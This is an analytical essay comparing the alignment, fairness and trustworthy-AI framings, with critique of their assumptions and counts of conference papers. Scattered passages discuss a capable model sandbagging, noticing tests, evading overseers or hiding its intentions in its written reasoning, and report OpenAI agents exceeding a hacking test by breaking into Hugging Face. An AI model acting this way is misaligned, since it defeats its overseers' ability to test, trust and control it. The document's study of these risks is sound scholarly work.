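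By 2018 some companies' product teams were trying to make their systems fairer. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. They found that in some areas the solutions in the research literature did not match the difficulties these teams faced. Fairness seems to have spread as a goal faster than methods for achieving it.

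### Trustworthy AI and its red lines

"Trustworthy AI" became a standard goal largely through the work of a European Commission committee. In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write ethics guidelines. In the final version, published in April 2019, they defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and listed seven requirements for it, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination.

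One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the guidelines that same month in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He wrote that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. He and a colleague had been responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their examples included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, the group's chairman asked whether they could drop the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry representatives, and other members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The group's published text used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger also thought the term "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy.

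This account comes from one participant, Metzinger, who lost the argument. In the public draft of December 2018, the group admitted that its members disagreed about how far the listed concerns were justified. That supports part of his account but doesn't show who pressed for the changes. Metzinger called the guidelines short-sighted and deliberately vague, but also the best in the world at the time.

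Some of the red lines later returned. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained four prohibitions, and the European Union added more before adopting the Act in 2024. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited practices including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases. It also forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It is debatable how far that rule would apply to a tool like COMPAS, which also uses criminal records.

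Social scoring is the only one of Metzinger's three examples that the Act bans. The Act excludes military systems, so it doesn't restrict autonomous weapons. It places duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, but it doesn't prohibit a model because people can't understand or control it. Social scoring was probably the easiest of the three for European governments and companies to give up.

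The preamble to the Act cites the group's seven requirements, which suggests that the guidelines helped prepare the law, though critics could say they also let industry operate under voluntary principles for several years. The objection removed from one document still came up in politics, and anyone who looks for closure only in a field's own texts could miss that.

### Who paid for ethical AI

Some critics think companies funded discussion of AI ethics to avoid regulation. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, made this charge in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, December 2019). He argued that a government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or even ban it, and that companies encourage either of the first two options to avoid the third. His evidence included a dispute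 over what the Partnership on AI, founded by large technology companies, should tell policymakers about risk scores in criminal justice.

Ochigame could see how particular projects worked, but one laboratory is a small sample for inferring what companies intended for a whole field. The Partnership's 2019 report on risk scores was also more critical than his argument might suggest, and documented serious shortcomings in the tools. But it set out ten requirements for using them responsibly, and he said companies prefer such requirements to a ban.

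Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at funding more systematically in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This is good evidence that companies had opportunities to influence research, but it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Testing whether it did would require comparing the work of funded researchers with that of similar researchers who took no such money, and computer science departments may have few of them.

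Individual papers suggest that sponsors tolerated a good deal of criticism. The Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which helped fund the kind of work Ochigame complained about, also funded *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), which catalogues the choices and assumptions behind definitions of fairness. danah boyd worked at Microsoft Research when she and her co-authors called for "heavy resistance" to new technology in cases too complex to model, so her employer's money evidently didn't prevent her from making that argument. But their main example was courtroom risk scores such as COMPAS, which Microsoft did not sell. A harder test of that tolerance would be how a company treats employees who object to its own products.

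### Three framings compared

| | Alignment | Fairness | Trustworthy AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Sponsors** | Philanthropists at first, then companies and governments | Universities, foundations and technology companies | The European Commission, with industry members on its expert group |
| **Measurable target** | None in 2014; human raters' preferences by 2022 | Error rates and predictive value for each group | A list of requirements, and later legal duties |
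| **Ambiguity of the key word** | Aligned with whose intentions or values? | Equal in what respect? | Worthy of whose trust, and can a machine be trustworthy? |
| **Fate of outright refusal** | Yudkowsky considered giving up the technology in 2001 and rejected it; OpenAI shelved a model's release in 2026 | Critics published in the field's main venue; some cities banned police face recognition | The expert group removed "red lines"; the AI Act prohibited some uses |

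"Fair", "trustworthy" and "aligned" are all vague about whose standard counts. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017) proposes that a system can be fair only if its makers justify their definition for the setting in which people will use it, and give the people it affects a way to accept or reject that definition. The proposal would make just as much sense for "aligned". Ambiguity may help any of these words spread, but it can't explain why alignment in particular did well.

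A measurable target seems to help engineers adopt a goal, as error rates did for fairness and raters' preferences did for alignment. "Trustworthy AI" became a standard goal without one because a government backed it. All three goals also had sponsors with interests of their own.

Alignment is unusual because it began with machines that did not exist. Soares and Fallenstein wrote about such machines, whereas ProPublica studied people whom courts had already scored. Andrus and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Berkeley centre for AI safety research that Russell founded, see this difference in how fairness and AI safety researchers work. They associate fairness research with inequality, and AI safety with extinction and with problems stated in the most general terms. They think fairness researchers engage more readily with the social sciences, while AI safety researchers consider effects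 on society only in a narrow and formal way.

The starting point also affects how hard it is to refuse the technology. A county can stop using COMPAS and leave the decision to its judges, though their biases will remain. Refusing machines more capable than people would require stopping every developer who might build them, including those in other countries. Alignment researchers may be willing to consider refusal but prefer to solve the problem because refusal looks impractical to them.

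Andrus and colleagues recommend that researchers in both fields go through the five traps in reverse, starting with whether a technical solution is worth designing. In alignment research, that means first asking whether anyone should build the system that needs aligning.

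## Argument: what the alignment framing takes for granted

Alignment researchers can leave several questions unasked, including whether to build a system at all. The other questions they leave out depend partly on what they mean by "alignment", because a question that is awkward under one meaning can be the main topic under another.

### Three senses of "aligned"

Anyone who calls an AI system aligned has to know what is being aligned, and with what. Jha and colleagues sort the research literature by its answers to these two questions and describe three ideals.

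| Sense | What researchers align | With what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Task reliability** | The behaviour of a model, so far as they can measure it | What its developers intend |
| **Social judiciousness** | A system in use, including the people and institutions around it | An outside moral standard, such as fairness or truthfulness |
| **Takeover avoidance** | Whatever a future, very capable system optimises for | Any target that doesn't involve taking control from people |

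InstructGPT aimed at task reliability, while Soares and Fallenstein's mathematics was meant for takeover avoidance. Social judiciousness is easiest to see in a recommendation system. If its designers tell it to maximise clicks and it does so by making users addicted or more hostile to one another, it is task-reliable but socially misaligned. Better engineering won't help much, because the problem is what the designers asked for.

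The senses can also conflict over a single change to a model. Suppose a team halves the number of fluent falsehoods, or "hallucinations", that a language model produces. Its users get more correct answers and less misinformation spreads, so the model has improved in both task reliability and social judiciousness. Someone worried about takeover may still object that the team has made the model more competent. A model that understands the world better may also understand its own situation better. If it had hidden aims, it could use that knowledge to notice when it is being tested, do badly on purpose or evade its overseers. This person would therefore want the improvement only if it came with specific safeguards.

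Nobody has measured how large this conflict is. Jha and colleagues pose it as a research question, asking how often work that reduces hallucination also increases the abilities a scheming model would need. The example is also weaker than it seems, because the same objection applies to almost any improvement in a model's abilities. Their narrower example is more convincing, because the harm would come directly from an attempt at alignment. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If developers train a model to keep objectionable thoughts out of that reasoning, it looks better behaved, but it may only have learned to hide its intentions.

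Jha and colleagues accept that some work serves more than one ideal. Filtering a model's training data, for example, may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness, with little loss of task reliability. They deny that one larger ideal could unite all three, since a single step can advance one and set back another. They also argue that the disagreement can't be purely moral. Almost no one wants machines to take over, they reason, so people who give takeover avoidance a low priority must find a takeover implausible. But a person could think a takeover fairly likely and still work on discrimination, because they doubt that present research would prevent a takeover or because people are suffering from discrimination now.

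### Is the ambiguity strategic?

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that people who sell and study AI benefit when one word has several meanings. In public debate, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people. In technical work, it usually means success on a narrow stand-in, such as a model of raters' preferences. A developer can therefore appear to offer ethical assurance while promising only success on the stand-in. They call this practice glosslighting, in which a speaker uses a technically redefined word for its familiar associations and can retreat to the technical definition when someone objects.

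They also point out that when a conventional program did something its developer had not intended, people used a plainer word, "bug". A bug is the maker's fault, and customers expect the maker to fix it, whereas misalignment sounds like an unsolved scientific problem. The newer word has some justification, though, because no programmer wrote a line of code telling GPT‑4o to flatter people, so there was no such line to delete.

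Words in any language often have several related meanings, and LaCroix and colleagues call this polysemy mostly innocent. At first they say that strategic polysemy requires a speaker who intends to convey different meanings. Later they say that nobody need intend to deceive, and that it is enough if the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward it. The later version is much easier to satisfy. Biologists who wrote about "fitness" could have foreseen that outsiders would misunderstand them, and LaCroix and colleagues mention the terrible social consequences when people did, but we learn little from that about the biologists' motives.

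To show that the ambiguity is strategic, a critic would need to find the same speaker using the broad meaning of "alignment" to win trust and the narrow one to escape criticism. Some of the best-known uses of the word don't fit this pattern. The InstructGPT team volunteered the narrow meaning when they wrote that they had aligned their model to a specific group of people, and MIRI dropped the word "value" partly to prevent a misunderstanding.

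A case involving the European Parliament comes closer. Anthropic uses a method called Constitutional AI, in which models are trained partly by judging and revising their own answers against a written list of principles. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed et al., 2026) says that the Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives because the company claimed this method made them value-aligned, and that nobody independently checked the claim. The account relies on an earlier article by one of the co-authors. It also shows only half of the pattern, because it doesn't describe Anthropic retreating to a narrower meaning when challenged. The ambiguity seems to have arisen in an ordinary way, and companies now have commercial reasons not to clear it up.

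In discussing "AI safety", Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that guides what they do. The distinction is also useful for alignment. Many researchers would say that alignment concerns human values, and then measure which of two answers a rater picks. They can do this sincerely, so it is more useful to ask what each meaning leads them to assume than whether they are honest. Six assumptions come up repeatedly.

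### The system is an agent with goals

In everyday speech an agent acts on its own initiative and can deserve blame, but in technical work an agent can be any program that turns inputs into outputs. LaCroix and colleagues describe today's "agentic" products as a loop in which a model writes text, ordinary software runs whatever tool the text names, and the result goes back to the model, until a stopping condition is met. They think the apparent initiative is repeated calls to a model inside a structure that people designed. Drexler similarly complains that the field expects capable systems to resemble animals.

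When we picture an AI system as an agent with goals, it becomes harder to ask who set up the loop it runs in and why. The sentence "The agents broke into Hugging Face" already makes the agents the culprits, so OpenAI's decision to run them can seem like background.

But talk of goals doesn't require a mind. We can predict a chess program's moves fairly well by assuming it wants to win, and METR could usefully describe what OpenAI's agents seemed to be looking for. A loop that keeps trying until it gets round an obstacle is dangerous whether or not it intends anything. LaCroix and colleagues accept that "agent" has a long and legitimate history as a technical word, but object when people move from that sense to the everyday one. The word is also hard to avoid. At the same conference, LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*,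 cast the AI system as the "agent" in an economic model of delegation, though he added that it has no values except the objectives people program into it.

The assumption is weakest when people infer lasting drives, such as a drive to survive, from persistence at a task. Some researchers have reported that as models become more capable, their preferences fit together more consistently, as though the models were maximising a single quantity. Smart and colleagues ask why this should surprise anyone, since developers train models with methods based on that theory of choice. That may well explain the pattern, but it isn't very reassuring, because a system that has learned from its training to maximise something is still maximising it.

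### There is a coherent target to align to

Even when an AI system serves only one person, it can have several possible targets, and these can conflict. Someone who asks a chatbot for a crash diet has given it an instruction, but they may intend to get healthier, they might prefer a slower diet if they knew more, and they have an interest in not fainting at work. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets, and argues that researchers need to be clear about which one they mean.

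LaCroix points out that the set of things everyone prefers shrinks as the group grows, until nothing specific is left. Everyone may still favour justice, but "justice" is too vague for an engineer to train a model on.

The usual technical answer is to pool people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) objects that pooling hides disagreement. Suppose, for example, that 60% of raters prefer blunt medical answers and 40% prefer gentle ones. A reward model of the InstructGPT type would score blunt answers about 0.4 higher, which correctly predicts the 60% split. But the next stage of training pushes the model towards higher-scoring answers. Unless the penalty for straying from its starting point is strong, the model will be blunt nearly every time, and the 40% will rarely get the gentle answers they prefer. The paper adds that raters' judgements about one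 standard, such as politeness, get mixed up with their overall preferences.

To find out how much alignment research faces these difficulties, Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment. They reported that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in their place, and 91% did not specify which group's values they meant. These figures fit their argument but have problems.

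The first problem is that the study started from four highly cited papers, all on training models with human feedback, and collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. Researchers who cite papers about preferences will tend to use preferences, so the 82% partly reflects the search. The other problem is that the two annotators assigned to each paper often disagreed. They gave the same answer 75% of the time on whether the paper defined values, but they would have agreed about 67% of the time if each had said "no" to a random 79% of the papers. On whether values were "thin" or "thick", meaning abstract or rooted in a particular way of life, they agreed only 53% of the time. The study is decent evidence that technical papers on human feedback often skip the question of whose values count, but it isn't good evidence of how often the whole field does.

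If everyone assumes that alignment has a target, it is hard to ask what to do when people will never agree on one. Several people have asked anyway. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, thinks theorists should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could accept on reflection, rather than for the true moral principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for its particular job, rather than one powerful system aligned with humanity as a whole. We similarly expect different things of a judge and a defence lawyer.

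Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, roughly the assumption that people who reasoned together well enough would come to agree. They compare it to the axiom about parallel lines in geometry, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent system. They suspect that researchers could likewise work on AI safety without assuming convergence. In place of a single "human volition", they borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing together a large and varied quilt.

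The quilt is an attractive image for questions of manners, religion or taste, but it is less helpful when one community's choices can harm others. If a community let its AI systems explain how to make a pathogen, its neighbours could not treat this as local custom. Leibo and colleagues would still need some rules that apply to every community, and therefore agreement on a few things even without convergence on most.

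The strongest defence of the usual practice starts from that point. A group at OpenAI, whom Smart and colleagues quote disapprovingly, wrote in 2023 that there was "no need to solve human values" before aligning a very capable model well enough to avoid catastrophe. That is quite reasonable if the aim is to stop machines from seizing power, which even people who agree on little else want to prevent. But it doesn't tell a company how its chatbot should respond to questions about abortion, where no response will be acceptable to everyone.

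### The relation that matters is between system and principal

The principal is whoever delegates a task to the system. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observed that most technical discussion imagined one person and one agent. They called for "social value alignment", which would involve many voices. A two-party description easily leaves out other people the system affects. For example, a landlord might buy a program that screens tenants exactly as he wishes. The program is aligned with its principal, but that description omits the applicants it turns away.

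LaCroix tries to put people back into the account of alignment. He analyses misalignment along three dimensions: the system's formal objective may differ from the real one, the people in charge may be unable to see or check what it does, and different people may want different things from it. He divides these people into "shareholders", who build, run, use or profit from a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. He expects the most serious misalignment where the two groups don't overlap.

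His main example is predictive policing, in which police use software to decide where to patrol. The stated aim is to reduce crime. Since nobody can observe future crime, the developers train the software on past arrests, which depend heavily on where police have patrolled before. The software sends police back to the same streets, they make more arrests there, and the new arrests seem to confirm the prediction. Better data could correct the objective but would leave the other dimensions unchanged. Residents might still be unable to find out why the patrols keep coming, and they would still have had no say in whether to buy the software.

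The two-party picture makes it hard to ask how the system should treat people who never chose to deal with it. These people are also often missing from the discussion. A workshop report from Stanford Ethics in Society noted that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know a good deal about how systems affect people. The report left open what role these groups should play.

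Defenders can answer that the two-party problem comes first. If nobody can get a system to do what they intend, neither can a committee that fairly represents the public. This is true, and it is a good reason for some people to work on the simpler problem, but it doesn't justify treating the rest as an easy later step. The tools that let a committee direct a system also let a landlord or a police department direct it, and landlords and police departments are likely to use them first because they are the ones paying.

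### The remedy lies in training the system

As Britain was committing £100 million to a task force on AI models, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) warned in *Science* that the prevailing technical agenda could not deal with the critical questions. It called for a sociotechnical approach, which treats an AI system as part of a larger arrangement of people, organisations and machines. The risk from a hiring program, for example, depends on who uses it, whether rejected applicants can appeal and what other jobs there are. The objection had mainstream standing, since Nelson had recently run the White House's science office.

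If researchers assume that training is the remedy, they have little reason to ask whether a law, a right of appeal or a ban would work better. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, meaning the continuing work of deciding who sets a system's objectives, who checks it and how the people it affects can challenge it. He thinks nobody could ever "solve" alignment, because it is a matter of degree and a system is always aligned with some people rather than others.

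Another worry is who takes part in the training. Smart and colleagues use the term "alignment without humans" for papers in which AI models replaced human raters because the researchers regarded people as slow, expensive or unreliable judges of their own preferences. This approach may produce perfectly good models. But InstructGPT's contractors could at least disagree with one another in a way that the team could count, and having one model rate another's answers gives the public even less say in how models are trained.

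Two critics go further and attack the remedy itself, with less success. Marcus Arvan, whom Smart and colleagues cite, claims to prove that nobody can reliably align a language model, because any finite amount of evidence about its behaviour fits an infinite number of "misaligned" patterns that would show up only later. But this is true of everything we learn from experience. Our evidence about a bridge or a colleague also fits infinitely many ways they could fail tomorrow. Arvan needs a reason to think that language models are unusually likely to fail, and the number of possible failures doesn't provide one.

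Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, argues that alignment causes the disorders it is supposed to cure, as medical treatment sometimes does. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, ran 262 simulations in which several copies of commercial models talked to one another. When he gave the models heavier safety instructions, including an order to check each output against a list of principles, they complied in public but expressed more conflict about complying in their private text. However, a model ordered to examine its own conduct will naturally write about it. The instructions and filters he varied were added to finished products, so the simulations are evidence about those additions and show very little about whether training harms a model. This is one author's preprint, and other people would need to repeat the work before it could be strong evidence.

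Technical researchers have a good reply to Lazar and Nelson, which is that institutions depend on technical work. A regulator who forbids chatbots to encourage suicide needs someone who knows how to stop them from doing it. LaCroix says his approach complements training methods and doesn't replace them. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* likewise presents its proposals as an extension of safety work, and finds a lot of overlap in what the different camps want. Some alignment researchers also go beyond training and study how to monitor a model or look inside it. The remaining disagreement is about how much money and talent should go to changing models, compared with changing the organisations that use them.

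### The system will be built

Researchers who ask how to align a very capable system usually assume that someone will build one. Gebru and Torres (2024) challenge this assumption in *The TESCREAL Bundle* by examining where the goal of building AGI came from. The title refers to a group of overlapping movements that includes effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, asks on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle* how AGI became a dominant goal. Gebru and Torres trace much of the motive to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the people who want AGI use the language of "safety" and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.

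Even if the critics are right about the history, it doesn't settle what we should do now. Some modern statistics also came from eugenicists, and we judge the methods by whether they work. Bloor's principle of symmetry applies too, because people who oppose AGI also have an intellectual ancestry. The critics' practical argument is stronger. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because one can write a safety test for a system only if one knows what it is for, as engineers do with a lift.

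LaCroix offers some support with a different argument. He thinks AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded partly because its target was narrow and easy to state and it directly affected few people. He predicts that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread into more settings and affect more varied people. He calls this a structural claim and hasn't tested it. The prediction is plausible for social judiciousness but may be wrong for task reliability, since larger and more general models have often been better at following instructions.

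The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes the objection without giving the history. It argues, in part, that researchers disagree about what AGI is, so a goal that was supposed to give the field a common direction has caused controversy instead. One can accept this and still worry about very capable systems, because a company could build something dangerous without anyone agreeing on what to call it.

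Alignment researchers can say that they don't favour building a dangerous system, any more than a lifeboat designer favours shipwrecks, but that if a rival company or country will build it anyway, someone should know how to make it safe. That is a fair answer to the charge of bad motives, but the research may also make the system more likely to be built. If it persuades managers, investors or governments that a system will be safe, they may go ahead with one they would otherwise have left alone, just as a better lifeboat might encourage a captain to sail in worse weather. We would need evidence of how people behave to know whether this happens.

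Giving a system a defined task is also a less reliable way to avoid alignment problems than it was. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were given a defined task, a hacking test, and went well outside it. Gebru and Torres could reply that the task was narrow but the system was general, which is what they object to. But following their advice now would require companies to withdraw general systems that hundreds of millions of people use, a much bigger demand than it would have been in 2014.

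### Only human interests count

The assumption that AI should be aligned only with humans gets the least attention. The usual target is "human values", and the possible targets Gabriel lists are things that people want, intend or value. Even LaCroix, who is trying to broaden whose interests count, defines stakeholders as individuals, communities and the public. He counts the carbon emissions from training large models as a harm, but mainly because they hurt poorer people more.

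Jha and colleagues' survey comes closest to a challenge in a single clause, which mentions Blaise Agüera y Arcas's criticism that by imposing alignment on AI systems, we lose the chance to learn from them. The survey also cites others who want alignment to be "bidirectional", with people adapting to machines as well. Neither objection quite challenges the assumption, since what we could learn from a machine is still a benefit to us.

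A fuller challenge would consider a system that runs a factory farm exactly as its owner, customers and local voters want. It would be aligned in every sense that Jha and colleagues describe, but the chickens would be no better off. If an AI system had interests of its own, a similar question would arise about training it to want what we want. As long as "aligned with human values" sounds like the best thing a machine could be, people are unlikely to ask whether human values are good enough.

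People care about animals, so a system that truly shared human values would too, but only as much as people do, and the methods in use capture even less than that. When a contractor compares two recipes for roast chicken, the choice records which recipe is better and not any concern the contractor has for chickens. A more modest reply is that machines that ignored human wishes for the sake of some wider good would be terrifying, and that people should widen their own concern first and let the machines follow. This seems right as a matter of caution, but it means that animals have to wait until people care more about them.

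### Which senses depend on which assumptions

Each of the three senses of "alignment" depends on a different subset of these six assumptions, but critics often attack them as though anyone who works on alignment had to accept all six.

| Assumption | Task reliability | Social judiciousness | Takeover avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system is an agent with goals | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for the usual argument, at least in the sense that the system steers towards outcomes |
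| There is a coherent target | Only the developers' intentions | Needed, and hotly disputed | A very small one: people stay in control |
| What matters is system and principal | Needed | Rejected | Often accepted |
| The remedy is training | Usually accepted | Rejected by many | Often accepted, alongside monitoring and containment |
| The system will be built | The system usually exists already | Not needed, since withdrawal is an option | Usually accepted, as a forecast |
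| Only human interests count | Usually accepted | Usually accepted | Usually accepted |

Only the last assumption appears in all three columns, and even there it is a habit rather than a requirement. Someone could count harm to animals as a bad social trend and still be consistent with the idea of social judiciousness.

Alignment researchers now ask whose values count, so the objection that they never do is out of date. LaCroix lists several methods for handling disagreement. In jury learning, a model keeps the judgements of different evaluators separate instead of averaging them. The "Habermas Machine" is meant to bring competing views into the open so that people can debate and revise them. Other methods aim for a range of acceptable answers rather than a single best one. Smart and colleagues describe a "pluralist turn" in the field, but they think most of it still depends on the economists'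 picture of people as bundles of preferences. LaCroix suspects companies will keep smoothing out disagreement, because a product with one consistent voice is easier to sell and to run at scale.

Defenders can also misuse the variety of meanings "alignment" has. If a critic complains that a company's chatbot serves the company, a defender can point to research on pluralism. If the complaint is that pluralism is vague, the defender can point to measured gains in following instructions. If the critic asks why the company is building such a powerful model, the defender can say that researchers need one to study takeover. Each answer may be true of some alignment research but not of the work the critic was asking about. To get a real answer, a critic has to first specify which sense of "alignment" they mean, and often which project.

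## Paper counts: what researchers publish and with whom

Anyone counting alignment papers first has to decide which ones qualify. Most people who have tried counted AI safety papers as a whole instead, and they defined AI safety differently. Their totals are still a useful check on the complaint that alignment grew at the expense of other research, because conference proceedings include researchers who gave no interviews and received no money from safety funders.

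### Safety and ethics papers, 2020 to 2025

Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing, and three much smaller ones specialise in ethics and society. They used a language model to sort the papers, by title and abstract, into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. They then used a model with longer instructions to remove papers that raised safety or ethics only in passing. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share for ethics in 2025.

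The conferences themselves grew a lot over those years, so the shares are easier to judge as numbers of papers.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Neither | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) | 2.7 times |

Ethics research grew faster than the conferences did. There were 1,213 ethics papers in 2025, and there would have been about 920 if ethics had only kept its 2020 share. Safety's share rose by 5.9 percentage points and ethics' share by 1.4, and both gains came from the share of research that concerned neither. The proportion of ethics papers published at the three specialist venues fell from 40% in the first half of the period to 32% in the second.

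Ethics does less well if the comparison starts after 2020. Its share of papers varied between about 5% and 7% over the six years, so the 6.0% in 2025 is below its best year. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, its share fell to 4.2% in 2025 from a peak in the middle of the period, though a rough calculation puts the 2020 figure nearer 3%. A critic could fairly say that ethics lost ground at the biggest conferences just as safety took off there. But the number of ethics papers in 2025 was almost certainly a record, because even a 7% share in 2024 would have meant only about 1,000.

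In these figures, ethics researchers did not publish less as safety researchers published more, which rules out the simplest version of crowding out. The figures can't show whether ethics would have reached 8% or 10% if alignment had never caught on.

Most of the growth in safety papers came late, with 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Research takes months to reach a conference, so this is roughly when we would expect papers from people who took up the subject after using ChatGPT, or after governments began to fund it. The dates therefore don't help much in choosing between these two explanations.

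### What counts as safety

Safety is a much bigger category than alignment. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 safety papers from the six years, of which 761 were on interpretability and 422 on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Alignment, defined fairly strictly, accounts for 548 papers, a quarter of the total: 398 on alignment training, 113 on how to supervise systems whose work is hard to check, and 37 on the theory of idealised agents. Over the same years the conferences published 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, more than three times the number on alignment.

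The theory of idealised agents, the kind of research MIRI called for in 2014, was the subject of about six safety papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. Its share of all safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% over the same period, as work on chatbots grew.

Some of the dangers that safety advocates talk about most in public hardly appear in the papers Silva and Oduro counted. They found 28 papers in six years on scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk and ways to control a model that may be working against its overseers. The number is probably low partly because people publish this work on company websites and forums, which the count left out.

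In their most striking comparison, 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers. Much of this difference follows from their definitions. They defined ethics as research on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, and safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A model given these definitions will tend to classify a paper about harm to people as ethics. They also instructed it not to count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. A paper on how to stop a chatbot from helping someone make a pathogen could therefore be recorded as not mentioning harm to people.

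Silva and Oduro anticipated the same problem with race and handled it better there. They checked which words each abstract used for racial harm and where the paper appeared, neither of which depends on the class the model had chosen. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the harm in safety terms. The three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254, although they publish 2.5% of all papers.

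Several of these papers examined safety's own methods and found that filters and training meant to make models less toxic could harm the people they were supposed to protect, especially speakers of African American English. Because this work was presented as ethics research, someone who reads only safety papers could easily miss it, which is a practical drawback of the separation, whatever caused it.

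Silva and Oduro concluded that their prediction about research on racial harm had held, because such research stayed at 5–7% of ethics research and remained concentrated in ethics venues. The number of race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69, slightly faster than ethics research as a whole. These findings are good evidence that the two subjects are separate, but they don't suggest that research on race declined.

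The labels seem fairly reliable. A second language model, from another company, matched 98% of the first model's decisions about which papers to keep as safety or ethics, and 85% of its decisions about whether the concern was central to the paper. Both models followed the same definition, though, so their agreement doesn't show whether the definition is a good one.

The relative sizes of the safety and ethics fields depend on how safety is defined. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller also sorted conference papers into safety and ethics, and Silva and Oduro compared the results for 4,317 papers in both collections. Silva and Oduro agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but on only 27% of those they had called safety, and put most of the rest under reliability or ordinary machine learning. Over the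 whole period, safety and ethics were about the same size under Roytburg and Miller's broader definition, but ethics was nearly twice as big under Silva and Oduro's narrower one. The claim that safety overtook ethics in 2025 depends on the narrower definition.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They took 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, linked every pair of co-authors, and measured homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group.

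Suppose four safety researchers and three ethics researchers have ten links among them. Five links join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Eight of the ten links are within a group, so homophily is 80%.

To judge whether this is high, we need to know what chance would produce. We can keep the links and shuffle the labels. Seven people make 21 possible pairs, and in 9 of those pairs both people have the same label, so random labels would give an average of 9/21, or 43%. We can also keep the labels and each person's number of links, but choose the partners at random. Researchers call these comparisons null models. If the real network has higher homophily than nearly all of the random ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

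Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1%, well above what either null model produced, which suggests a deep division. But they also classed 51% of the authors in this network as mixed, meaning people whose papers touched on both fields. If half of these researchers had worked in both fields, it is odd that so few collaborations crossed from one to the other.

This result comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled people. They scored each paper by how many safety and ethics keywords it matched. A paper that matched only safety keywords was purely safety, one that matched only ethics keywords was purely ethics, and one that matched both was mixed. They then combined the scores of each author's papers to label the author in the same way. Under these rules, a purely safety author can never have written a paper with a purely ethics author, because the paper would have to be purely both. If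 Roytburg and Miller had left out the mixed authors, homophily would have been 100%.

They presumably assigned each mixed author to the side that person leaned towards, which fits their other figures. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with their own side. Those figures give exactly 83.1% overall if every collaboration counts as safety–safety, ethics–ethics or one of each, with no mixed category. In that case, the split is milder than the 83.1% suggests. People who lean towards safety mostly write with others who lean the same way, but many of them have also done some work of the other kind.

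The method also exaggerates the division. Co-authors tend to share a label because they share a paper. Two people whose only papers are two they wrote together will always get the same label, whatever the papers are about. Roytburg and Miller broke this connection when they shuffled the authors' labels, so the random networks were bound to look less divided than the real one. A fairer test would have shuffled the papers' labels and then worked out the authors' labels again.

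I expect the division would still show up under that test, but less strongly. We also don't know how it compares with divisions between other research areas. Speech recognition researchers probably don't write many papers with computer vision researchers, and that isn't usually seen as a schism.

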